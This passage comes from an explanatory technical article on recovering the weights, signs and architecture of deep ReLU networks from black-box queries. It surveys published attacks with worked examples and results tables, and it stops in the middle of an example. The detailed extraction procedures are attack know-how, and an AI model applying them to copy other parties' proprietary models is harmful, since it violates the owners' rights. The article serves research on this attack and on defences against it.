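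Their second theorem shows that the boundaries determine the complete architecture and all the hidden weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling. Besides the assumption about slopes, it requires that the boundaries of any two connected neurons meet somewhere, and it excludes a negligible set of networks. A third theorem shows that the attacker can get the necessary information by querying, without knowing the architecture in advance.

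The condition that two boundaries meet can fail. This happens if one state of the earlier neuron always occurs with the same state of the later neuron. For example, the later neuron may be inactive whenever the earlier one is active. A small change to the weight between them then leaves the function the same, so no attacker could determine the weight. In other cases where the boundaries never meet, whether the weight is ambiguous depends on the rest of the network.

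### Following a boundary through the network

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm first searches for kinks along long line segments far from the origin, where the boundaries are more spread out and the kinks are easier to tell apart. Around each kink it finds, it searches many short segments, records where each one crosses the boundary, and fits a hyperplane to the crossings by linear regression.

The attacker next tests whether the boundary is flat everywhere by looking for kinks at distant points on the fitted hyperplane. In the example, an attacker who starts at (1, −1) fits the line x₁ = 1 and might then check (1, 5). Since z equals 10 there, it has no kink, and the attacker sets the original critical point aside for a later layer. The hyperplanes that pass the test belong to the first layer, and counting the distinct ones gives its width.

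For the second layer, the attacker goes back to the critical points they set aside and moves along each boundary:

1. From the known weights, they calculate where the current flat piece will meet the next known boundary. This takes no queries.
2. They search a short segment there to check that the kink reaches that far.
3. If it does, they fit a new hyperplane on the far side, calculate a weight from the bend, and continue from there.
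4. If it does not, the boundary has already bent at a neuron they have not recovered. The neuron they are following must then be in a deeper layer, so they set its critical point aside again.

The search stops when the boundary it is following has crossed the boundary of every neuron in the previous layer, or after a fixed number of steps. To reach the missing crossings sooner, the search picks a neuron whose boundary it has not yet crossed and moves toward where that boundary would lie if no other neuron switched between active and inactive along the way.

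This is harder when a boundary consists of separate pieces, so that no single path along it crosses every earlier neuron. It is also harder when the boundary is a closed surface of limited size, which random lines may miss.

Rolnick and Körding estimate that recovering the first layer takes on the order of n·N·log m queries, where n is the number of inputs, N the number of neurons in the whole network and m the number in the first layer. They expect about log m lines to be enough to cross every first-layer boundary. Each line crosses on the order of N boundaries, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes on the order of n queries. For deeper layers, the number of queries depends on how the boundaries intersect, and at best it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

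In the experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers, and the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. The networks were untrained, trained on MNIST, or trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. Every layer other than the one being recovered had 10 neurons. The number of queries for the first layer grew linearly with its width, as estimated. In the second layer, the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but recovered the others accurately. The experiments did not go beyond the second layer, although the theorems cover networks of any depth.

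### Peeling off the known layers

Each bend gives only one weight, and the attacker has to fit a new hyperplane to measure it. Carlini and colleagues instead recover many of a neuron's weights at a single critical point, using the second difference from the one-layer attack.

Suppose the attacker has recovered every layer before layer i, including the signs. Near a critical point x* of a neuron in layer i, no earlier neuron switches, so the known layers act as a single affine function. Changing the input by d changes the values entering layer i by Γd, where

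Γ = Dᵢ₋₁Aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ D₁A₁.

The attacker can calculate this whole matrix. If the neuron has incoming weights w, the second difference with step h is

f(x* + hd) − 2f(x*) + f(x* − hd) = a·h·|w·(Γd)|.

Here a is the neuron's combined effect on the output through all the later layers. It is unknown but cancels in ratios, as before.

In a deeper layer, changing a single network input usually changes many of the layer's inputs at once, so the attacker can no longer measure one weight at a time. Instead, the attacker measures along random directions, slightly more of them than there are unknown weights, and treats each measurement as a linear equation in w. Measuring along sums of these directions determines the relative signs, as before, and solving the equations by least squares gives the signature.

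The neurons A and B from the earlier one-layer example can serve as a known first layer. Their pre-activations are x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 and x₁ − x₂ + 1. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 4.

The point (2, 1) is critical for this neuron, because A and B both output 2 there and 6 − 2 − 4 = 0. Axis directions keep the arithmetic simple:

| Direction d | Change in A and B | Second difference divided by a·h | Equation |
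|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | w_A + w_B = 2 |
| (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 7 | 2w_A − w_B = 7 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 9 | 2 + 7 = 9, so the signs agree |

The solution is w_A = 3 and w_B = −1. In practice, the attacker does not know a and sees only the ratio 2:7, so they recover (3, −1) up to a factor. At the critical point, 3·2 − 1·2 + b = 0, so the bias is b = −4.

Sometimes the attacker can go further and treat the rest of the network as a separate, smaller one. If every list of non-negative values is the first layer's output for some input, the attacker can choose those values directly. Daniely and Granot use this in their algorithm for two hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues' equations require less control, but they have a unique solution only if Γ has enough independent directions, which it often lacks in deep networks.

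### Partial signatures

An inactive neuron outputs zero, and a small change to the input leaves it at zero, so its outgoing weights don't affect the measurements. The point (0, 5/3) is also critical for the second-layer neuron above, but B is inactive there. The two axis measurements at this point are 3 and 6, which are 3 times A's incoming weights, 1 and 2. Neither measurement depends on w_B, so the attacker gets a partial signature with w_B missing.

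Carlini and colleagues expect about half of the previous layer's neurons to be inactive at a typical critical point. An input that activates all of them would avoid the problem, but it may not exist. The attacker therefore combines partial signatures from several critical points of the same neuron. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1, 4, 3, −5) and two critical points give the following:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
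|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critical point | 1 | −0.5 | missing | 1.5 | missing |
| Second critical point | −4 | 2 | −8 | missing | 10 |
| Second, divided by −4 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | missing | −2.5 |
| Merged | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Both partial signatures contain the first two weights in the same ratio, so they probably come from the same neuron. Dividing the second signature by −4 puts both on the same scale, and each then supplies the weights missing from the other. Each weight in the merged signature is half its true value.

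Testing a match requires at least two shared entries, because one entry only sets the common scale, and any two non-zero numbers agree after rescaling. More shared entries make an accidental match less likely. The test also assumes that different neurons have different weight ratios. The defence TraintoDefend changes how similar a network's weight vectors are, so *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* concentrates on measuring and grouping signatures.

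Because of rounding errors, the entries two signatures share never agree perfectly. Carlini and colleagues link two signatures if enough of these entries differ by less than about 10⁻⁵, and treat each group of linked signatures as one neuron. They estimate the scaling factor between two signatures as the median ratio of their shared entries. They don't divide each signature by its first entry because, if that weight is close to zero, its relative error is large and dividing by it spreads the error to all the others. If two signatures match poorly, they may get a better estimate of the factor by going through a third signature that matches both well.

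### Which layer does a kink belong to?

The attacker uses the same comparison to sort kinks by layer, first treating every critical point as if it came from the first layer. A first-layer neuron gives the same signature at each of its critical points, while a deeper neuron's apparent signature depends on which earlier neurons are active. For example, the second-layer neuron above gives (2, 7) at (2, 1) and (1, 2) at (0, 5/3). The attacker keeps the signatures that recur and discards the ones that appear only once.

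The rule can also go wrong in this example. At (0, 5/3), the apparent signature is (1, 2), the same as A's, because A is the only active first-layer neuron there. Comparing biases would expose this mistake. Carlini and colleagues considered it exceedingly unlikely that critical points from deeper layers would agree by chance. But Liu and colleagues show that two critical points of the same deeper neuron can agree because all the neurons in the layers between are in the same state at both points. This is a bigger problem in deeper networks.

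For later layers, the attacker can exclude the kinks of known neurons by calculating where those neurons switch on or off along a search line and searching only the gaps between those points.

### Filling in the missing weights

After many merges, a signature may still have gaps because some neuron in the previous layer was inactive at every critical point in the group. The attacker then follows the target neuron's boundary until the missing neuron becomes active. This resembles Rolnick and Körding's procedure, but here the attacker uses a bend only to reach a new region and measures another partial signature there.

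The attacker follows the boundary by moving perpendicular to its estimated normal. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the attacker leaves the boundary before reaching the next bend. Carlini and colleagues therefore take a shorter step first, search nearby for the true kink, and correct the direction before continuing.

At the bend, the attacker doesn't know where the boundary goes next. They search along the edges of a small square centred on the crossing point and find four kinks, two on each boundary. They keep doubling the square until more than four appear, which means the square has reached another neuron's boundary. In the largest square with only four kinks, they ignore the two on the known neuron's boundary, and the other two show the path of the boundary they are following.

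With hundreds of inputs, there are many directions to choose from at each step. Carlini and colleagues try 1,000 random directions and take the one that brings the missing neuron closest to switching. This takes several orders of magnitude fewer queries than choosing a direction at random, which would also work eventually.

Once the last hidden layer is complete, the attacker solves for the output layer as in the one-layer attack.

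### Stopping errors from growing

Carlini and colleagues' slope measurements give the first-layer weights to about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. If the attacker continues without correcting this error, it grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer. The calculated inputs to the third layer can then be so inaccurate that the attacker completely fails to recover that layer's weights.

The refinement step from the one-layer attack prevents this if the attacker applies it to each layer before starting the next. They again search for true kinks near the estimated boundary, but every critical point x now gives an equation in the values entering the layer:

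w·hᵢ₋₁(x) + b = 0.

The attacker needs at least as many critical points as there are neurons in the previous layer. The earlier layers must also be accurate, because the attacker calculates hᵢ₋₁(x) from their recovered weights. Under these conditions, the step roughly doubles the number of correct bits. If the equations have no good solution, for example because too many searches hit another neuron's boundary, the attacker keeps the old estimate.

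Finding the extra critical points can take a long time. Liu and colleagues report that in tests by Foerster and colleagues, refinement took 33 times as long as signature recovery. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this time by collecting many more critical points at the start and reusing them. They also leave out points where the kink is shallow, since a small error in slope then causes a large error in position. This made the first layer of one network three times as precise.

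Another source of error is the arbitrary scale of each recovered neuron. If some neurons in the previous layer have much larger scales than others, the equations for the next layer become numerically unstable. Liu and colleagues rescale the columns of the system before solving it and undo the rescaling afterwards. In the third layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per hidden layer, this made the partial signatures about ten times as precise and raised the share of critical points that merged with others from 88.9% to 96.2%.

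An attacker can also reduce errors by using every output of a network that has several. When a neuron switches, the slope of every output changes by a multiple of the same vector, so each output gives a separate measurement of that neuron's signature. Earlier attacks used only one output. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) combine all the outputs without extra queries, using a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits the noisy measurements. This improved precision in their tests on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic.

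If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, the relative sizes of these changes across the outputs also give its outgoing weights up to a factor. Abad and colleagues explain that this isn't enough to peel the network from the output end as well, because the attacker would still lack the biases and signs and would have no reliable way to tell which kinks come from the last hidden layer.

### Results on networks with two and three hidden layers

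Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with Rolnick and Körding's on two small networks, then tried their own attack on two larger ones. The errors mean the same thing as in the one-layer comparison.

| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 2²² (about 4.2 million) | 2⁻³·⁴ (about 0.09) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
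| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁶ (about 66,000) | 2⁻³⁸ (about 4 × 10⁻¹²) | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | failed in ten attempts | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁷·¹ (about 140,000) | 2⁻³⁸·⁷ (about 2 × 10⁻¹²) | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁷·⁸ (about 230,000) | 2⁻²³·⁴ (about 9 × 10⁻⁸) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
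| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁸·⁵ (about 370,000) | 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ (about 7 × 10⁻¹³) | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

(Carlini and colleagues list 420 weights for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer widths give 200 + 400 + 20 = 620.)

On the network that both attacks recovered, Carlini and colleagues' algebraic attack used 64 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's algorithm, and its largest weight error was about 17 million times smaller. This comparison does not support the thousandfold saving in queries that Carlini and colleagues claim. Their attack also has the advantage of being given the architecture, which Rolnick and Körding's algorithm has to discover. Knowing the layer widths tells the attacker when they have found every neuron, but it does not make the weights more precise.

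Carlini and colleagues' attack used about 310 queries per weight on the smallest of their four networks and 92 on the largest. It was least accurate on the only network with three hidden layers, 40-20-10-10-1, where the worst-case error was more than 10,000 times larger than on the other three. With only one such network, we can't tell whether the extra layer was the cause. All four networks are far smaller than the one-layer network of 100,000 weights in the same paper.

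## How is the sign of each neuron found?

A neuron's signature doesn't determine which side of its boundary the neuron is active on. In a single hidden layer, the attacker can find the active side by moving the input so that only one pre-activation changes. Deeper in the network this is usually impossible, but the attacker still needs every sign before starting on the next layer. Foerster and colleagues found that a single wrong sign makes the next layer's signature recovery fail.

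Flipping signs in the second layer made the copy less accurate in a test on a network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Accuracy measured against the original network fell to 94.5% with one flipped sign, to between 55% and 68% with five, and to 27% with 28.

### Why one neuron can no longer be moved alone

In this example, the known first layer consists of the earlier neurons A and B, with pre-activations x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 and x₁ − x₂ + 1. The second layer has two neurons, P with pre-activation 3A − B − 4 and Q with pre-activation A − 2B + 3, where A and B stand for the outputs of the first-layer neurons.

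At the input (2, 1), A and B are both active, and the attacker can change their outputs independently, which makes it possible to change P while holding Q fixed. At (0, 5/3), B is inactive, so a small change to the input can change only A. Any change in A changes Q by the same amount and P by three times as much, so no such change can move P without also moving Q.

A layer's degrees of freedom are the number of independent directions in which small input changes can move the values entering it. This number is the rank of Γ, the matrix that turns a small input change into a change in those values. The rank depends on the input, because the input determines which neurons are active. Each further layer multiplies Γ by another matrix, which cannot raise its rank, so one layer with few active neurons limits the degrees of freedom of every later layer.

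If half the neurons in each layer are inactive, one might expect the degrees of freedom to halve each time. They fall more slowly, because each weight matrix spreads the remaining directions over all the neurons of the next layer. Directions are lost mainly when a layer has fewer active neurons than there are directions left. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured the average rank over 10,000 random inputs in a 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 network trained on CIFAR-10, where 256⁽⁸⁾ means eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each:

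| After hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 127 | 80 | 71 | 68 |

Repeated halving would have left only two directions for the eighth layer. Still, 68 directions are far too few to move each of 256 neurons separately.

Carlini and colleagues could use their one-neuron test on deeper layers only in networks they call sufficiently contractive. The attacker picks the values that should enter a layer and works backwards to an input that produces them. The values must be non-negative at every step, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so it is not enough that the layers never get wider. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that each layer must be about half as wide as the one before. The attacker can check whether a network is contractive enough without any queries, by trying to calculate such an input.

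### Trying every combination

For all other networks, Carlini and colleagues try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for a layer of n neurons. To test one combination, they use a set of critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. As in the refinement step, each point x gives an equation w·hᵢ(x) + b = 0, but here w and b are unknown and they calculate hᵢ(x) using the guessed signs. They then check whether some non-zero w and some b satisfy all the equations. If the guess is right, a solution exists. If it is wrong, there is almost certainly none, provided that each neuron in the current layer is active at some of the points and inactive at others.

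Every guess reuses the same critical points, so the number of queries grows only linearly with the width of the layer, but the computation doubles with each extra neuron. In the second layer of small networks, Foerster and colleagues put the time at 194 seconds for 20 neurons, about 36 hours for 25, and about two months for 30. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ combinations of signs.

### One linear system for the whole layer

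Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods that run in polynomial time. The simplest finds all the signs in a layer together. Near an input x, a small change Δ changes the output by

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = G·Dᵢ·Aᵢ·Γ·Δ,

where G describes how the outputs of layer i affect f through the later layers. The attacker knows Γ, and knows each row of Aᵢ up to a factor. They can therefore calculate y = ÂᵢΓΔ, where Âᵢ holds the recovered signatures, and write

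c·y = f(x + Δ) − f(x).

The unknown c has one entry per neuron. If a neuron is inactive at x, its ReLU blocks the change, so its entry is zero. An unknown factor in the signature can change the size or sign of an entry, but it can't make a non-zero entry zero. With n suitable choices of Δ, the attacker has n equations and can solve for c. They then choose each neuron's sign so that its calculated pre-activation at x is negative if its entry is zero and positive otherwise.

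Suppose the attacker has recorded P correctly, as 3A − B − 4, but recorded Q with the wrong sign, as −A + 2B − 3. At (4, 1), A and B both output 4, so P is active and Q is really inactive. Suppose also that the later layers multiply P's output by 2 at this point.

| Step | Recorded change in P | Recorded change in Q | Change in f | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h along x₁ | 2h | h | 4h | 2c_P + c_Q = 4 |
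| h along x₂ | 7h | −4h | 14h | 7c_P − 4c_Q = 14 |

The solution is c_P = 2 and c_Q = 0, so Q is inactive. The recorded formula gives Q a pre-activation of −4 + 8 − 3 = 1, which would make it active, so the attacker reverses Q's sign.

The method uses n + 1 queries and solves one linear system for all the neurons, while the one-neuron test solves a separate system for each. In practice, rounding turns the zeros into small numbers, so the attacker has to set a threshold for what counts as zero, which gets harder as networks get deeper.

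The system has a unique solution only if the layer has at least n degrees of freedom. At (0, 3/2), where B is inactive, the attacker can change only A. If the later layers multiply Q's output by 1 there, the only equation is

3c_P − c_Q = 1.

Both (c_P, c_Q) = (0, −1) and (c_P, c_Q) = (1/3, 0) satisfy it. The first means that Q's recorded sign is wrong, and the second means that P's is. Further steps from this input cannot distinguish the two cases.

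In a network that doesn't widen, the method usually works for the first two hidden layers. The attacker can choose an input that activates the entire first layer, which preserves full control over the second. For the method to work beyond those two, each layer would again have to be about half as wide as the one before it.

### The neuron wiggle

For most deep layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues accept that the other neurons will move too, and try to make the target neuron move most. They call a small change in the values entering a layer a wiggle. The method goes as follows:

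1. Take a critical point x* of the target neuron, whose recovered signature is ŵ.
2. Project ŵ onto the directions that the attacker can control at x*, and shrink the result to a small vector δ. Among all controllable changes of that length, δ moves the target neuron most.
3. Calculate an input change Δ that produces it, so that ΓΔ = δ.
4. Query f at x*, x* + Δ and x* − Δ, and compare the two changes in output, R = f(x* + Δ) − f(x*) and L = f(x* − Δ) − f(x*).
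5. If |R| > |L|, vote that the recorded sign is right. Otherwise vote that it is wrong.

The attacker can construct the wiggle without knowing the sign, since reversing ŵ only swaps the two sides. The target neuron is active on one side, where its large change can reach the output, and inactive on the other, where its ReLU blocks the change. If the network has several outputs, the attacker compares the lengths of the two output-change vectors.

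A single vote can be wrong because the other neurons affect both sides. Suppose that adding Δ activates the target. Write S for the target's effect on the output, and N for the combined effect of the other active neurons. Then

R = S + N and L = −N.

The vote is right when |S + N| > |N|. Squaring both sides and cancelling N² gives S² + 2SN > 0. This always holds if S and N have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it holds only if |S| > 2|N|.

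At P's critical point (2, 1), Q is active. The wiggle for P changes A and B by 3h and −h, which the attacker produces by moving the input by (h/3, 4h/3). P then changes by 10h and Q by 5h. If the later layers multiply P's output by 2, the vote depends on what they do to Q's:

| Multiplier for Q | S | N | R | L | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20h | 5h | 25h | −5h | right |
| −1 | 20h | −5h | 15h | 5h | right |
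| −3 | 20h | −15h | 5h | 15h | wrong |

The attacker repeats the test at many critical points of the same neuron and counts each result as a vote on its sign. Different neurons in later layers are active at each point, so the multipliers change. A vote is certain to be right if S and N have the same sign, or if they have opposite signs and |S| > 2|N|. If same and opposite signs are equally likely, at least half the votes are right, and even a weak signal gives the right answer a majority. The share of votes for the winning sign is called the confidence and ranges from 0.5 to 1.

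### How strong is the signal?

Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate the signal for a layer in which every weight vector is a random unit vector with n entries. With full control, the attacker chooses δ parallel to the target's weights, and a wiggle of length 1 changes its pre-activation by 1. The same wiggle typically changes each other neuron by about 1/√n, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Those changes look small, but there are about n of them, and their combined length is

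√(n × 1/n) = 1.

The signal and the noise are thus about equal at the start. If the attacker controls only d directions, they must use the projection of the target's weights onto those directions, and its typical length is √(d/n). The noise stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about

√(d/n).

(The model in the paper's appendix, in which the attacker matches d of n random signs, would strictly give d/n. Projection gives the formula that Canales-Martínez and colleagues state.)

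With d = 68 and n = 256, the ratio is 0.52. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one critical point to the next, and there is one output, a vote is right about 60% of the time, compared with 69% under full control. A majority of 200 such votes would be wrong for about one neuron in 500.

The square root makes the decline gradual, so the wiggle can work in expansive networks, where the linear system can't. Canales-Martínez and colleagues built a 100-200⁽³⁾-10 network with random weights, in which exhaustive search would have to try 2²⁰⁰ sign combinations per layer. Using the wiggle, they found every sign in the first two hidden layers, at 16 to 19 seconds per neuron. They expect it to fail if a layer is far wider than the input or the narrowest earlier layer. It also works poorly in narrow layers, because random vectors with few entries are often far from perpendicular.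 In the two-neuron example, the best wiggle for P still moves Q half as much as it moves P.

### The last hidden layer

The voting depends on later layers changing the multipliers from point to point. Only the fixed output layer follows the last hidden layer, so the multipliers there don't change. If a neuron's outgoing weights in that layer are small compared with its neighbours', the wiggle can give the wrong sign at point after point.

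Canales-Martínez and colleagues use the fixed multipliers to set up another linear system. First, they measure the second difference at one critical point of each neuron k and divide it by the size of the change in that neuron's pre-activation. This gives the neuron's multiplier gₖ, including its sign. For any input x, they can also calculate the pre-activation eₖ from the recorded weights and bias. Let sₖ be 1 if the recorded sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. With one output,

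f(x) = Σ gₖ[sₖ·ReLU(eₖ) + (1 − sₖ)·ReLU(−eₖ)] + b.

Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this becomes

f(x) − Σ gₖ·ReLU(−eₖ) = Σ sₖgₖeₖ + b.

The attacker can calculate everything on the left from one query. On the right, only the sₖ and the output bias b are unknown, so for n neurons, n + 1 random inputs give enough equations to solve for them. The total, including the second differences, is 4n + 1 queries, plus those used to search for critical points.

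With one output, a unique solution requires the last hidden layer's weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if that layer is wider than the one before it. More outputs can help because each gives another set of equations for the same signs.

### The CIFAR-10 test

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried all three methods on the 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 network, which has 1,249,802 weights and biases. It classifies 52.5% of the test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected ReLU network on this task. They assumed the signatures were already known, so the test covers only sign recovery, not extraction of the whole network from queries alone.

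The linear system found all the signs in layers 1 and 2, using 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. The separate method for the last hidden layer found all the signs in layer 8 in about 189 seconds, most of it spent finding critical points. The wiggle was meant for layers 3 to 7, but they ran it on all eight, with 200 critical points per neuron:

| Hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
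|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signs out of 256 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

That makes ten errors among 2,048 neurons. All ten were in roughly the lowest-confidence tenth of their layers, which the attacker would re-examine anyway.

Finding each neuron's sign took 234 seconds on average. The neurons in a layer are independent, so a computer with 256 cores could process a layer in about four minutes and all eight layers in about 32 minutes. The widely quoted 32 minutes is a projection from the time per neuron. Processing all 2,048 neurons one after another would take about five and a half days.

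The confidences also show that the votes are far from independent. Some neurons are easy at nearly every critical point, and others are hard at most of them. If every vote had the same chance of being right, the neurons in a layer would have similar confidences, but in layer 7, 12 of the first 16 neurons scored above 0.9, while two of the three wrong ones scored 0.53 and 0.56.

### Neurons that more votes do not settle

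Foerster and colleagues found that testing more critical points often doesn't fix the remaining errors, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected it to. In Foerster and colleagues' networks, confidence in a neuron's sign settled after about ten points, and testing more than 15 to 25 points hardly increased the number of correct signs. Confidence was typically above 0.75 for correct signs and averaged 0.64 for wrong ones.

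They trace the problem to neurons with very similar weights. A wiggle that moves one of them also moves the others, so the noise no longer comes from many small, unrelated changes. To test this, they altered the weights of two hard neurons from an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 32 neurons. The wiggle gave the right sign when they moved a neuron's weights away from its neighbours' and the wrong sign when they moved them closer, with high confidence in both cases. More votes can't help a neuron that gets the wrong sign this way, because most of the votes are wrong.

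The problem also affects a related activation. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reports a higher failure rate for it, in tests with up to 4,000 critical points per neuron.

Foerster and colleagues therefore stop after 15 points and set aside the neurons with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. They then start recovering the next layer in parallel, once for every possible combination of the missing signs. They can detect a wrong combination because the next layer's signatures can't be recovered consistently. If some signatures do appear, the supposed critical points for them are wrong, so no neuron switches there and L and R are repeatedly almost identical.

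Five uncertain neurons require 32 parallel runs. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks examined, there were never more than ten uncertain or wrong neurons, so at most 1,024 runs would be needed. This is manageable, but the search is again exponential in the number of hard neurons. For the easy neurons, using 15 points instead of 200 made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster in tests on small networks, and finding the signatures became the slower part of the attack.

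### Combining votes with equations

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by using the signs they can find most confidently with the wiggle to make the linear system solvable. At an input x, they pick the neuron they are most confident is inactive and remove its unknown from the system, since its entry in c must be zero. They repeat this with the next most confident inactive neuron until the remaining unknowns have a unique solution, which gives the signs of all the other neurons, including the hard ones.

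The wiggle resolves the earlier ambiguity between P and Q at (0, 3/2). If it has confirmed P's recorded sign, then P is inactive at that point, because 3·1 − 0 − 4 = −1. Setting c_P = 0 in 3c_P − c_Q = 1 gives c_Q = −1, so Q is active and its recorded sign is wrong.

With 68 independent equations for 256 neurons, the attacker would need an input at which enough neurons are inactive to remove 188 unknowns. Liu and colleagues easily found such inputs by running random ones through the layers they had already recovered, which takes no queries.

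They also found that the attacker can get more equations from nearby linear regions that differ only in the earlier layers. These regions share the same unknown c, because c depends only on which neurons are active in the target layer and the layers after it. The regions let the attacker move the target layer's inputs in different directions, so combining their equations can raise the rank, sometimes enough to make the votes unnecessary.

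In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the wiggle alone found all eight signs in only two of layers 2 to 8, and as few as five in some others. The combined method found every sign. In layers 4, 5 and 8, the extra equations gave a unique solution without any votes.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, again assuming that all earlier layers were correct. They limited the total to a million critical points, because reaching 200 points for some neurons would have taken too many queries. The wiggle made 15 errors and the combined method made none. Liu and colleagues describe these results as high-confidence, but in layers 5 to 7 the lowest confidence among the neurons the system relied on was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the layer and on how they chose the input. This is below the 0.75 that Foerster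 and colleagues found typical of correct signs.

The combined method can still fail when the wiggle gives a wrong sign with high confidence. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normal Alignment* that if the wiggle wrongly marks an active neuron as inactive, the attacker removes a nonzero unknown and the whole system of equations gives wrong answers. Foerster and colleagues produced such high-confidence errors by moving a neuron's weights closer to its neighbours'. The combined method therefore runs in polynomial time, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right signs unless the equations alone have a unique solution.

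## How deep a network has been recovered from queries alone?

The deepest networks that researchers have recovered from raw outputs alone have eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Liu and colleagues recovered two such networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and the copies are accurate on about three quarters of the inputs tested. Some papers report results on far larger networks, but in those experiments the researchers already knew part of the answer. For example, Canales-Martínez and colleagues already had every signature when they ran the sign experiment on the CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million weights.

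The difference matters because an attacker with only queries has to recover each layer using their own estimates of the earlier ones, so errors accumulate. Even much more access may not be enough to recover the deepest layers, though. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights, but on their largest synthetic ReLU network it found no neurons in the deepest hidden layer in any of eight runs. It found 51 to 57 when the activation was a leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of each negative value instead of replacing it with zero.

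### Where the earlier attacks stopped

Foerster and colleagues combined the signature method of Carlini and colleagues with the sign methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues in one program, and timed the stages on networks trained on standard datasets. With their faster sign recovery, recovering an MNIST network with two hidden layers took 98 minutes, down from at least 150. Signature recovery was the bottleneck in their benchmark, although researchers had expected it to be sign recovery.

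The clearest case is an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. Recovering the first layer's signatures took 2 hours 46 minutes, but the second layer's took only about 8 minutes because each neuron there has 16 incoming weights instead of 784. In the fourth layer, the program had found 6 of the 16 neurons when Foerster and colleagues stopped it after 36 hours, and in the eighth it found none. The program was given the correct earlier layers each time, so these results don't include the effect of accumulated errors.

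Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the signature method. Both faults are mild in shallow networks and get worse with depth, so a faster computer would not have helped much.

### When the equations have too many solutions

The equations for a neuron's signature have a unique solution only if the attacker can vary the inputs to its layer in as many independent directions as the previous layer has active neurons. The attacker cannot do this if any layer before the previous one has fewer active neurons than the previous one.

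Suppose a third-layer neuron has weights (2, 1, 1) from three second-layer neurons, all of them active, but only two first-layer neurons are active. Small input changes can then move the second-layer outputs in only two independent directions, say (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Up to a common factor, the measurements give

w₁ + w₃ = 3 and w₂ + w₃ = 2.

Every vector of the form (3 − t, 2 − t, t) satisfies both equations. A standard least-squares solver returns the shortest one, (4/3, 1/3, 5/3), and the original attack would record this as the signature even though its ratios are wrong.

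This is more likely in deeper networks because any earlier layer can have too few active neurons. If each layer independently has an 80% chance of having enough, the chance that all of them do is 51% for three layers and 21% for seven. In the fourth layer of the 8-wide MNIST network, only about 6% of critical points gave equations with a unique solution.

Liu and colleagues therefore keep the whole set of solutions at each critical point and look for where two such sets intersect. At another critical point of the same neuron, different first-layer neurons may be active, so the attacker controls different directions. If those directions are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), the measurements give w₁ − w₃ = 1 and w₂ = 1, again up to a factor. The solutions are λ·(1 + s, 1, s) for any s and λ. Setting this equal to (3 − t, 2 − t, t), the solutions from the first point, gives t = s = λ = 1, so the only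 vector in both sets is (2, 1, 1).

The example has three equations and three unknowns, and such a system usually has a solution even when the two critical points come from different neurons. To avoid false matches, Liu and colleagues merge two points only if there are more equations than unknowns. Each previous-layer neuron that is active at both points supplies one equation, so the example would need one more such neuron.

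With this repair, at least 90% of the target layer's critical points became usable in the MNIST network. Intersecting the sets three at a time would make still more usable but slow the attack considerably.

### Deeper neurons that pass for the target layer

The original attack assumes that any group of more than two matching signatures belongs to the layer it is working on. The second-layer neurons P and Q from the sign example show how this can go wrong. Suppose a third-layer neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 5. Wherever P and Q are both active, its pre-activation is

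(3A − B − 4) + (A − 2B + 3) − 5 = 4A − 3B − 6.

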